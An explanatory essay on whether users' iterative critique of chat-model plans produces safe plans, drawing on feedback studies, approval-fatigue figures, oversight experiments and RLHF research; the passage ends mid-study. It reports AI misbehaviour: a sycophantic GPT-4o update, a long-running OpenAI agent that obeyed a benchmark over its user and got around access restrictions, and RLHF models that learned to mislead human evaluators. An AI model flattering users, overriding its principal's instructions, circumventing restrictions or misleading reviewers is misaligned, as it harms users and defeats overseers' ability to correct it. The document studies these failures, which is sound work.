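# Iterative human critique of language model outputs and whether it produces safe plans

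## The critique loop and the standards a plan must meet

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Most people use it as a chat model, like ChatGPT or Claude, and many ask it for plans, such as how to move savings, change a diet or repair something in the house. A plan is an ordered set of steps meant to reach a stated goal, whether a person, a program or an AI agent (a model that acts through other software) carries them out. The first version seldom suits the user. The user objects to something, the model produces a new version, and this cycle, called the critique loop, repeats until the user has no more objections.

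Designers of AI agents use the loop deliberately. In *Human Reflection*, a design pattern from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, the agent presents its plan to the user or a human expert, who comments on which steps to update or replace. The cycle repeats until that person approves the plan. If the user is the only approver, the pattern requires no other test of the plan. Many users already trust these systems. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes a survey of 4,189 UK adults that the consumer organisation Which? ran in September 2025. More than half used AI to search the web, and around half of the AI users trusted what they received to a "great" or "reasonable" extent.

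### A plan in two rounds

Suppose a woman's bedroom loses power whenever she runs her 1,400-watt heater and 1,300-watt hair dryer together. She lives in an older American house with a fuse panel, where each fuse cuts off its circuit when the current gets too high. She asks a chat model how to stop the outages. The first draft of its plan is to install a new 15-ampere fuse and run one appliance at a time.

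She replies that the mornings are cold and she needs both at once. The model revises the plan to run the heater on an extension cord from the kitchen, which is on another circuit. She objects that someone will trip over the cord and says she would rather have a fix at the panel. The model then proposes replacing the 15-ampere fuse with a 30-ampere one, which is cheap and takes five minutes. She accepts the plan and carries it out, and the power stays on.

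The conversation is invented, but the mistake is fairly common. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) notes in its guide to home wiring hazards that consumers sometimes replace a fuse that keeps blowing with a higher-rated one. Old screw-in sockets take fuses of different ratings, so the new fuse fits. But a 15-ampere household circuit can carry about 1,500 watts, and her two appliances draw 2,700, or roughly 23 amperes at 120 volts. That current won't blow the new fuse, but it overloads the unchanged wires in the wall and can start a fire.

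Both of her criticisms were sensible, and each revision did what she asked.

### The five steps and how each can fail

The loop has five steps: the model drafts, the user inspects, the user criticises, the model revises, and at some point the user accepts.

A draft can contain a false statement, omit a necessary step, or repeat a mistake from the request. In the Which? tests, Laughlin and his colleagues asked six AI tools how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance", when the yearly limit for these tax-free British accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice on investing the full £25,000, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure. A user who believed the limit was £25,000 and asked ChatGPT or Copilot the same question would have started the loop with her own error in the first draft.

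Inspection fails when the user skims, and also when she reads closely but does not know what to look for. The woman with the heater checked her plan for cost, effort and tripping hazards, but not for the capacity of the wires, because she did not know it mattered.

At the third step the user has to put an objection into words, and CSIRO lists limited or ambiguous feedback among the drawbacks of its pattern. A clear objection can still be wrong. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) includes a case in which the critic, another model rather than a person, recommended an efficiency shortcut in a plan that was already correct. The revision dropped a data-processing step that the task needed, which made the plan incorrect. In another case from the same paper, a round of reflection improved a plan by removing a made-up search step and replacing a single click with the double click that opens a folder.

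When the model revises a plan, it can reword a fault without fixing it, or it can fix the fault but break something that was right in the previous version, which is called a regression. In the heater example, only the first draft was safe.

The last step, the user's acceptance of the plan, is the easiest to misread. She may accept because the plan is good, because she is tired, or because she has run out of things to say. Her silence is good evidence only about the faults she would have noticed.

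### Accepted, correct and safe

People often confuse three standards when they call a plan good. The user accepts a plan when she is willing to act on it. A plan is correct when its steps can be carried out and reach the stated goal. It is safe when carrying it out causes no serious harm, including harm that the user did not think to rule out. The user can decide by herself whether she accepts a plan, but whether it is correct and safe depends on how fuses, tax rules or human bodies work.

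The 30-ampere fuse meets the first two standards, since she accepted the plan and it stopped the outages, but it fails the third because it left her with wiring that can catch fire.

Researchers who study robot planning have defined the difference between a correct plan and a safe one precisely enough for a program to check. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, give the example of a robot told to put down a knife while a child is nearby. The robot can follow the instruction by leaving the knife on the table, where the child can reach it, or by putting it in a drawer and closing the drawer, which avoids that danger. Each task in their benchmark has two versions. The model sees only the version with the goal and the available actions, while the other adds the conditions under which an action causes danger.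 A program checks the plan against both versions and classifies it as infeasible, feasible but unsafe, or feasible and safe.

In this scheme, danger depends on both the action and the situation. Putting a knife on a table, for example, is harmless in an empty kitchen. A critic who judges each step on its own can therefore approve a dangerous plan. *CAPSafe* (2026), another benchmark for robot planning, similarly found that several models that caught over 91% of unsafe actions when judging them individually still had trouble keeping whole plans within the safety constraints.

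Whether a plan can be correct but unsafe depends partly on how the user words the goal. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* describes a 60-year-old man in Seattle who wanted a healthier alternative to table salt (sodium chloride). After consulting ChatGPT, he used sodium bromide instead for three months and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His bromide level was roughly 230 times higher than normal. The plan was correct but unsafe if the goal was to remove chloride from his diet, and incorrect if the goal was to eat more healthily. People tend to type the narrow goal when they mean the broader one, so a plan can do exactly what they asked and still harm them.

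BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* reports that the doctors could not verify what the man and the chatbot had written, which weakens the case as evidence. But according to Live Science, the doctors asked ChatGPT similar questions themselves, and it again offered bromide as an alternative without a health warning.

### Non-experts and hidden flaws

A non-expert, or lay user, is a person who lacks the knowledge to judge a plan without help. The term depends on the task, so a surgeon is an expert on a plan for an operation but usually a non-expert on a plan for a home fuse panel.

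Whether a flaw is visible or hidden likewise depends on the user. It is visible if this particular user could notice it on inspection, and hidden if they would not. The oversized fuse is hidden from the woman who fits it but obvious to any electrician. CPSC makes a similar point about the wiring itself. In its studies of residential electrical fires, an inspection would probably have caught the conditions behind most of the serious ones. Any saver who knows the limit could notice that the £25,000 allowance is wrong, but one who doesn't know it would miss the error however carefully they read.

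Practical skill does not always help a person find the problem with a plan. Internet Retailing covered a chatbot at Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, that gave a customer in Queensland a six-step procedure for replacing the plug on an extension cord. The Electrical Safety Office's *Don’t do your own electrical work*, which sets out the state's rules for householders, names that job as one that only a licensed electrician may do. A customer who had wired many plugs in another country could have found all six steps sound without realizing that the work required a licence.

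The critique loop removes visible flaws more reliably than hidden ones. Each round gives the user a chance to correct a flaw she notices. She can't criticize a flaw she doesn't see, so a revision removes it only by chance, and can just as easily add another hidden flaw. By the time she accepts the plan, it should have few visible flaws left, but she can't tell how many hidden ones remain.

### What a criticism changes in the model

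The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers make a chat model. In pre-training, they feed a very large amount of text to a neural network, a large web of simple connected computing units. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, whenever the network makes mistakes. The resulting base model can continue a text but has not been specifically trained to answer requests. In instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on example requests paired with good answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare alternative answers and mark the one they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. Training then adjusts the chat model's weights so that answers with high predicted scores become more likely. Developers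 also use other signals, such as automatic checks on mathematics and computer code. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that at this stage the company considers, among other things, whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them.

All of that happens before the user types anything. When the woman with the heater objects to the extension cord, her message becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next answer, but the model's weights don't change. Her objection can change this plan, but if her neighbour asks the same question the next day, he may well get a plan that uses the extension cord again.

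Some systems retain a little more between conversations. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents with a memory that stores a user's preferences and retrieves them in later conversations. Such an agent might recall that she dislikes trailing cords without any change to the model's weights.

Feedback used in training, by contrast, changes the model's weights and therefore the answers other people get. A conversation in which a user corrects the model can also be used for training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations in the consumer version of ChatGPT unless the user opts out, and even a user who has opted out sends OpenAI the whole conversation by pressing thumbs up or thumbs down. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic also stores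 the entire conversation when a user presses either button.

A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, which is closer to acceptance than to correctness. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of accuracy. It flattered them and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably contributed, though it blames a combination of changes. The small group of users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

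### What "reliably" would mean

The critique loop reliably produces safe plans if only a small share of the plans users accept at the end of it would cause serious harm when carried out, and if somebody knows that the share is small.

Zhang and colleagues use a similar measure called safety precision, the share of plans reaching their goal that are also safe. The safest model they tested, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 81.4%, so nearly one in five of its working plans triggered a danger. That figure does not apply to people using models at home, because the researchers built every task around a danger, no human criticised the plans, and newer models have since come out. For the critique loop, the rate has to be the share of accepted plans that are harmful. If 1,000 conversations end in 800 accepted plans and 40 of those are harmful, the rate is 5%, regardless of what happened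 in the other 200 conversations. Criticism can lower the rate by repairing bad plans or by leading users to abandon them.

One good outcome is weak evidence about how often accepted plans are harmful. If one in ten were harmful, nine users out of ten would still be satisfied. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, someone would need to check about 300 accepted plans of the same kind and find none harmful. Users cannot do this checking because they cannot see the flaws that matter most, and some harm is delayed. For example, an oversized fuse may be in place for years before the wiring overheats.

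The rate is also specific to the kind of user and the kind of plan. Electricians who criticise wiring plans may well get a low rate where their customers do not. The acceptable rate depends on the stakes. A failure rate of one in twenty is a nuisance if the result is a bad packing list, but nobody would accept it if the result is a house fire.

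## How users criticise model outputs and when they stop

Users make most of their criticisms of a model's output in short replies in the middle of a conversation, so researchers have to pick them out of ordinary chat. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, did this by hand with conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million exchanges between people and 25 chat models. One of them read the first 300 conversations in which the user wrote more than once. Of the 223 that were in English and not offensive, 77 contained at least one comment by the user on the model's previous answer, and there were 101 such comments in all.

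### Five kinds of feedback

The researchers sorted the comments into five types. The table shows the count for each type, with invented examples of comments from the woman whose heater and hair dryer keep blowing a fuse.

| Type | What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Makes the request again | "I'm asking how to stop the power going out." | 37 |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have included | "Which fuse is the one for the bedroom?" | 24 |
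| Error with correction | Points out a mistake and says something about how to fix it | "No, the kitchen socket is on the same circuit." | 18 |
| Error without correction | Only says that the answer is wrong | "That won't work." | 13 |
| Praise | Thanks the model or says it did well | "Great, thanks!" | 9 |

Only 18 of the 101 comments both pointed out an error and helped the model fix it. "That won't work" could refer to any step of a plan, and a user who repeats her request doesn't explain what was wrong with the first answer. The woman in the original example gave more helpful objections than most, explaining that she needed both appliances at once and that someone might trip over the cord, but she still ended up with a dangerous fuse.

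The counts are approximate. A second person relabelled some of the conversations and agreed fairly well on which comments were feedback (a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The researchers also used a language model to search the whole collection, and it flagged about 174,000 pieces of feedback. But only 43% of the passages it flagged in the hand-labelled conversations were correct, so the larger number is not more reliable.

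Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the same five types but labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Some came from WildChat, a collection of logs from a free chatbot service, which they consider closer to everyday use than LMSYS. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward. The sample is small, and long conversations are not typical, because users satisfied with the first answer have no reason to continue. Those who do continue seem to spend most of their messages reacting to the model's latest output.

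Much of this criticism expresses personal preferences. The main experiment in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found that feedback helps models fix the problems it targets. The paper also used a model to separate general criticism from personal preferences, such as a user asking for a pasta recipe and later adding that it should be vegan. The model classified 47.9% of the feedback as applicable to everyone asking the same question. A person who checked 165 of these classifications agreed with 86%. A plan can therefore go through several rounds of criticism that fit it to the user's wishes without anyone testing whether it is safe.

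Praise is also weak evidence of quality. Liu and colleagues examined the messages that led to praise in LMSYS and found many users encouraging a model to do something harmful that it should have refused.

Users also let errors pass. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite a sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, in which other researchers found 48 errors but only 11 instances of user feedback. Most of the errors probably drew no comment, though people may have expected less of chatbots then.

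### Ways of intervening

A typed criticism can express almost anything, including a worry that has no obvious place in the plan. The woman could write "I'm nervous about fire" without knowing which step might cause one. But she can't control how much the model changes in response, and it may rewrite steps she was happy with.

Some systems let users edit the plan itself. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, mention two, Cocoa and Magentic-UI, that show the plan as a list whose steps the user can add, change or delete. Their own prototype, AMBIPOM, shows it as a diagram. Each box is a task for one of several AI agents, and arrows show which results each task needs. Users can intervene in four ways:

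- They can comment on the whole plan, and the model writes a new version.
- They can select a few boxes and comment on those, and the model rewrites only the selection.
- They can change boxes and arrows by hand, without involving the model.
- They can merge several boxes into one or split one in two, by hand or with the model's help.

Editing by hand lets a user make exactly the change she wants, but she has to know what to change. If she knows that a 30-ampere fuse is dangerous, she can delete that step in seconds. Otherwise, the step will seem just as acceptable to her in a diagram as in a chat.

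He and colleagues tested the AMBIPOM prototype on 13 people at an industrial research lab, all of whom used language models daily or constantly. Each participant repaired faulty plans for eight questions, such as one about the average tuition at top universities. They used AMBIPOM for half of the questions. For the other half, they used a simpler version that allowed only comments on the whole plan and basic manual edits. In 169 of their 178 typed comments, participants told the model what to do, for example to split a step. In the other nine, they described a problem and asked the model to correct it. These users had usually worked out the repair before they wrote anything, which a non-expert often can't do.

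Participants found commenting on the whole plan easy but risky, and one compared it to rolling dice. Editing by hand gave them more control but took more effort. Many combined the two, typing a comment to make a broad change and then fixing details themselves. Plans made with the extra tools were slightly worse overall than those made with the simpler version, although the model-assisted merging and splitting reduced mental effort.

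Choosing between two plans requires less of the user than criticising one. Chatbot Arena, the website from which the LMSYS conversations come, shows people answers from two unnamed models and lets them pick the better one. The choice shows which answer the user prefers but not why, and the better of two plans can still be dangerous. If the woman had seen the 30-ampere fuse next to the plan to run one appliance at a time, she would probably have chosen the fuse, because it let her use both appliances at once.

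With agents, users can also approve or refuse each action. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked permission by default before running a command or changing a file. A permission request shows the user the actual command before it runs, while a plan usually doesn't include it. But a yes or no applies only to that command, so it's a poor way to object to the overall direction of a series of commands.

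### When users stop

In about two-thirds of the million LMSYS conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered, the user wrote only once and so never criticised an answer. Users in longer conversations seldom say why they are leaving. The 223 conversations contained only nine cases of praise, so in most of them the last message doesn't show whether the user accepted the answer, lost interest or gave up.

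Beginners give up more often, at least in programming. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) used a model to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Among sessions that had clearly run into trouble, such as failed tests or a frustrated user, 19% of those with novices ended in failure without any code written, compared with 5–7% of those with more experienced users. The model judged expertise partly by how precisely people gave directions and what they asked Claude to check, so the comparison is not entirely independent of how well the session went.

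Users give up because of problems they can see, such as an error message, so giving up seldom protects them from a hidden flaw.

Users can also lower their standard for accepting outputs during a session. In He and colleagues' study, where sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes, 10 of the 13 participants began by inspecting the plan thoroughly before running it. As they tired, they checked intermediate results less and accepted outputs that looked plausible. Their trust in the model-assisted features rose over the same period.

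### How often users approve what agents propose

Agents give better data on acceptance than chats because the software records each approval. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), an article about figures Anthropic released in August, reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of plans.

The article's figures don't support its conclusion that people are good at judging plans. Users often reject a plan just to ask for another version, and the rejection rate doesn't show whether the rejected plans were worse than the accepted ones. The 97% figure is also hard to interpret by itself, because most commands from a coding agent are harmless and even a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

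Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for an experiment on human review of individual commands, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The researchers secretly replaced one routine permission request in each session with a dangerous one, and the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. They caught about 17% at the start of a session but only 5% after more than 50 requests, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention approval fatigue.

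The testers worked in isolated environments, where they may have been less careful than on their own computers. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the result, because it used the experiment to support making auto mode the default. In auto mode, a separate program screens the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. That program caught 89% of the dangerous commands. Even if people do several times better on their own machines, they would still miss many dangerous commands.

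*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had added rules that approve certain commands automatically. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all approval requests turned off.

Users supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises an Anthropic study from February 2026, reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions or more. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study, describes this as a gradual build-up of trust. It adds that part of the change may come from users adjusting the default setting because they prefer to give Claude more independence, as they learn what it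 can do.

The same users interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as letting the agent work and stepping in when something seems unusual. This may use their attention better than approving every command, but it works only if the problem looks unusual to them early enough to stop it.

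Reviewers of finished code show a similar change. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests (proposed code changes that someone else must approve) from AI agents. Between their least and most experienced periods, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The pull requests hadn't become smaller, and the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell.

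A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), checked whether approval was simply rising over time, perhaps because the agents were improving. It found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval while the date hardly mattered, though about a third of reviewers did not follow the pattern. Neither result shows that the additional approvals were mistakes. Approval rates alone can't show whether reviewers learned which agent-written changes need little attention or became careless.

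### An approved plan does not bind the agent

A user who approves an agent's plan approves a description of what it will do. The agent then works out each action as it goes, using the plan, its other instructions and whatever it encounters. Unless the developer has added a separate control, nothing stops the agent from doing something other than what the user approved.

An agent that follows the plan still has to make many choices that the plan left open. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. If a plan includes the step "free up disk space", the agent could empty a cache or delete old photographs, and either would match what the user approved.

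Software can enforce part of a plan. In AMBIPOM, the diagram determines which agent does each task and whose results that agent receives. But each agent still chooses its own searches, calculations or code, so the user has approved the order of the work without seeing most of the work itself.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what can go wrong when an agent works for hours or days. In one internal test, such a model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The public benchmark it was working on had instructions to submit results to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions instead of the user's, and got around restrictions meant to prevent outside access in order to publish the results on GitHub.

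OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. In another case, each step could look acceptable to the user while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. Having the user approve every step would therefore not reliably prevent that outcome.

These are a few incidents from one company's internal testing, and OpenAI does not say how often they occurred. OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to retain instructions better and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

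When the monitor detects a problem, it can pause the work and prompt the user to review it and decide whether the agent should continue. OpenAI has been adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions, since people could start approving frequent warnings without reading them, as they do with other requests.

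## Whether a non-expert can find the flaw

Asking a user to review a plan helps only if she can tell a flawed plan from a sound one. Researchers can test this by checking which plans are flawed, showing people a mix of flawed and sound plans, and recording which ones each person rejects.

### Misses and false alarms

A person who inspects a plan can make two kinds of mistake. She can accept a flawed plan, which is a miss, or reject a sound one, which is a false alarm. Each has its own rate:

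- The miss rate is the number of flawed plans she accepts, divided by the number of flawed plans she sees.
- The false-alarm rate is the number of sound plans she rejects, divided by the number of sound plans she sees.

These terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) applies the theory to recommender systems and also defines the hit rate, which is 1 minus the miss rate. For plans, the hit rate is the share of flawed plans that the person rejects.

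A low miss rate can be misleading. A user who rejects every plan never misses a flaw, but her false-alarm rate is 100%. The theory therefore separates a person's sensitivity (how well she distinguishes flawed plans from sound ones) from her criterion (how much evidence she needs before she rejects a plan). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas, where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate:

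Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(20%) is about −0.84. Someone with a d′ of 0 can't tell flawed plans from sound ones at all.

Suppose a wary user rejects 80% of flawed plans and 60% of sound ones, while a trusting user rejects 40% of flawed plans and 20% of sound ones. The wary user catches twice as many flawed plans, but both users are equally good at telling flawed plans from sound ones (d′ = 0.59). They differ only in how readily they reject a plan, with a criterion of −0.55 for the wary user and 0.55 for the trusting one. Warning the trusting user to be careful might only make her reject more plans of both kinds, without making her better at telling them apart.

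The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. That figure alone doesn't show whether they missed the rest because they couldn't recognise the danger or because they had fallen into the habit of approving.

How often flaws occur also matters. He and colleagues had three models write 200 plans each for their benchmark questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans, GPT-4o-mini produced 28 and the newer GPT-5-mini only 5. The table shows what would happen if a user with a hypothetical hit rate of 60% and false-alarm rate of 20% inspected the plans from the last two models. The counts are rounded.

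| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans among the 200 | 28 | 5 |
| Flawed plans she rejects | 17 | 3 |
| Sound plans she rejects | 34 | 39 |
| Flawed plans she accepts | 11 | 2 |
| Share of accepted plans that are flawed | 7.5% | 1.3% |

The user's inspection roughly halves the share of flawed plans in both cases, but using the better model reduces that share more. With GPT-5-mini, 39 of her 42 rejections are mistaken. A user who discovers this may reasonably inspect plans less closely, and then she will miss more of the few flaws that remain.

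Her hit rate would probably not stay at 60% either. He et al. found that most faults were wrong links between steps or mismatched inputs and outputs, while the overall logic was usually sound. A reader who only checks whether a plan makes sense as a whole could easily miss them.

### Judging plans for a robot

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people judge plans for the gripper problem, a simple task in which a robot with two grippers must carry balls between rooms until each ball is in its target room. The researchers recruited 30 adults online and paid a bonus for correct judgements. Most had used language models, and about three-quarters used them for planning at least occasionally.

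Each participant judged two plans from each of four planners, in random order:

- The solver was a conventional planning program that searches systematically for a sequence of steps. All its plans were correct.
- The plain language model was GPT-4o. Half its plans were correct.
- The explained model came with a written explanation of why each plan was right or wrong. Half its plans were correct.
- The refinable model let participants have part of the plan rewritten. Half its plans were correct.

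A wrong plan might tell the robot to leave room 1 when it is actually in room 3, or it might leave a ball in the wrong room. Participants rated their trust in the planner, saw more information or a rewritten plan, and rated their trust again. They also accepted or rejected each plan. The table gives the average number of correct judgements out of two, where guessing would give 1. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two planners were equivalent for the participants. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

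| Planner | Correct judgements out of 2 | Compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 1.76 | p = 0.071, not significant |
| Plain model | 1.52 | |
| Explained model | 1.76 | p = 0.020, significant |
| Refinable model | 1.38 | p = 0.285, not significant |

People judged the plain model's plans correctly 76% of the time. The screen showed everything they needed: where the balls started, where they should end up and each step in between. A patient person could have found every flaw by tracking the robot with pencil and paper. But a flaw in a plan for a diet or a fuse panel may depend on a fact the plan doesn't mention, so accuracy would probably be below 76% for hidden flaws like these.

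The total combines misses and false alarms, but the solver's result allows a rough estimate of each. All the solver's plans were correct, so every wrong judgement about them was a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate was 12%. If participants rejected the plain model's sound plans equally often, they must have accepted about 36% of its flawed ones. But they trusted the model less than the solver, so they may have rejected more of its sound plans and accepted fewer of its flawed ones.

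Explanations significantly improved participants' judgements, but this is weak evidence about the explanations a chat model gives. The researchers wrote the study's explanations by hand, and each one stated whether the plan was right. If the plan was wrong, the explanation also named the problem, such as a ball the robot had failed to move. Participants read this before judging the plan, whereas with the plain model they judged it before learning the answer. Even after being told the answer, they got 12% of the judgements wrong. A real model may be wrong about whether its plan is correct, and it can give a confident explanation of a bad one.

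Refinement is closer to the critique loop, although participants didn't write any criticism. They chose one of two lines in the plan, and the model rewrote everything from that line onward. They then judged the new plan, which could still be wrong. Their accuracy was 69%, against 76% with the plain model, but with only 30 people the difference could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed the model would correct itself and so checked the revision less critically. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

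Trust moved in the opposite direction. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the refinable model was 4.12 before the rewrite and 4.45 afterwards, compared with 3.97 and 3.85 for the plain model. This difference was not significant either, and it may be due to feedback rather than the appeal of refinement. After judging a plan from the plain model, participants learned whether it was correct, and half the time it was wrong. The researchers describe no such feedback for the rewritten plans, so participants had less reason to lose trust.

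Participants trusted the solver significantly more than the plain model, and their trust in it rose from 5.68 to 6.27 once they learned that its plans were correct. People can therefore adjust their trust sensibly when told whether a plan is correct, but a user at home usually isn't told before acting. A later study of 248 people examined trust in flawed plans for everyday tasks.

### Inspecting an agent's work

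People who inspect a finished product can test it as well as read it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code, some of it with silent defects, which produce no error message. Participants ran tests and looked at the outputs, but they didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Sometimes they had useful evidence and misread it.

Participants were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied considerably. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether they had checked enough. The woman with the heater would have the same problem if she tested her new 30-ampere fuse by running both appliances for an hour. The lights would stay on and she would feel reassured, but the test doesn't measure the temperature of the wires in the wall.

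An error message or other visible failure could prompt participants to look more carefully, though the effect didn't always last.

Better displays have not solved the problem so far. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, a long list of the agent's steps mixed with summaries, participants missed small errors with important effects. The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. In question-answering tasks, people using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

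Saving time has some value. But if users become more confident without becoming more accurate, they may also accept flawed work more readily. A designer who relied only on users' opinions of the new display would then overestimate how much it helped.

### Choosing the more helpful plan

A user who can't find a flaw might still sense which of two plans is better. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, compared the plans that people preferred with the plans that helped them. Their 300 questions were math word problems and trivia that required several facts. For each question, a language model wrote two plans that described how to reach the answer without giving it away. The 126 participants saw both plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately, or called it a tie.

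The software then gave each participant one of the two plans at random, regardless of which one they had picked. Participants worked through the plan one step at a time, with a calculator for the mathematics or a search tool for the trivia, and had three minutes to answer. The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan.

Strong participants may succeed with a bad plan and weak ones may fail with a good plan, so simple averages can mislead. The researchers corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its usual form, the probability that a person answers correctly is

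P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question when using that plan, and γ is how sharply the result depends on skill. Balepur and colleagues estimated these values from accuracy and, for correct answers, speed. Both plans in a pair were for the same question, so the plan with the lower β was more helpful.

The majority preferred the more helpful plan in 52.0% of the mathematics pairs and 55.7% of the trivia pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

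Noise in the measurements could account for part of this result. There were only about seven attempts per plan, so the researchers must sometimes have labelled the wrong plan as more helpful, especially when the two were nearly equal. Such errors pull the agreement towards 50% even if people have some ability to choose the better plan. In a second comparison that avoids this problem, participants who happened to receive the plan they had picked were about as accurate and fast as those who received the other one.

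People consistently tended to choose shorter plans, and for trivia they also liked plans that repeated words from the question. In the mathematics problems, none of the features the researchers measured predicted which plan helped, but for trivia, shorter plans helped a little.

Balepur and colleagues then read all 129 pairs in which most people had preferred the less helpful plan. Some problems only appeared once someone carried out the plan. In one example, users had to find the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces originated. Most people preferred a plan with a single search, but the search tool took one user to an irrelevant page. The other plan split this into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it answered correctly.

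Familiarity also misled people. In a basketball problem, most people preferred to work with the season's total points and divide by the number of games at the end. Only 30% of those who used that plan got the answer right, compared with 100% of those who worked out the points per game first, though both methods are mathematically valid.

This limits what we can learn from the study about finding flaws. The researchers had checked the plans beforehand, and when they examined 100 failed attempts using the least helpful plans, most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly. Participants were therefore mostly predicting which sound plan they would use well, which may be harder than noticing a wrong step. Nearly everyone could see obvious mistakes. A few comparisons included a clearly incorrect plan to test attention, and the researchers excluded only seven people for failing their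 attention checks.

Balepur and colleagues also tested six reward models. For trivia, all six agreed more often with what people preferred than with what helped them, but for mathematics only two did. A chat model trained on scores like these may learn to write plans that appeal to people without learning to write ones that help them.

### Whether training for approval hides errors

Training could also make flaws harder for a non-expert to find. If raters accept wrong answers that come with confident arguments, RLHF could make a chat model more convincing without making it more accurate.

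Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this happened under a standard training procedure. They used models that were small for the time, with about seven billion weights each, and tested them on two kinds of task. In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the programming task, it wrote a short program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem.

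The researchers trained one version of the reading model with a reward model trained on ratings of answers to reading questions, and another with a general reward model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two easiest tests. This was meant to imitate a human reviewer, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own.

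People then judged the models' answers from before and after this training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes for each reading question. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

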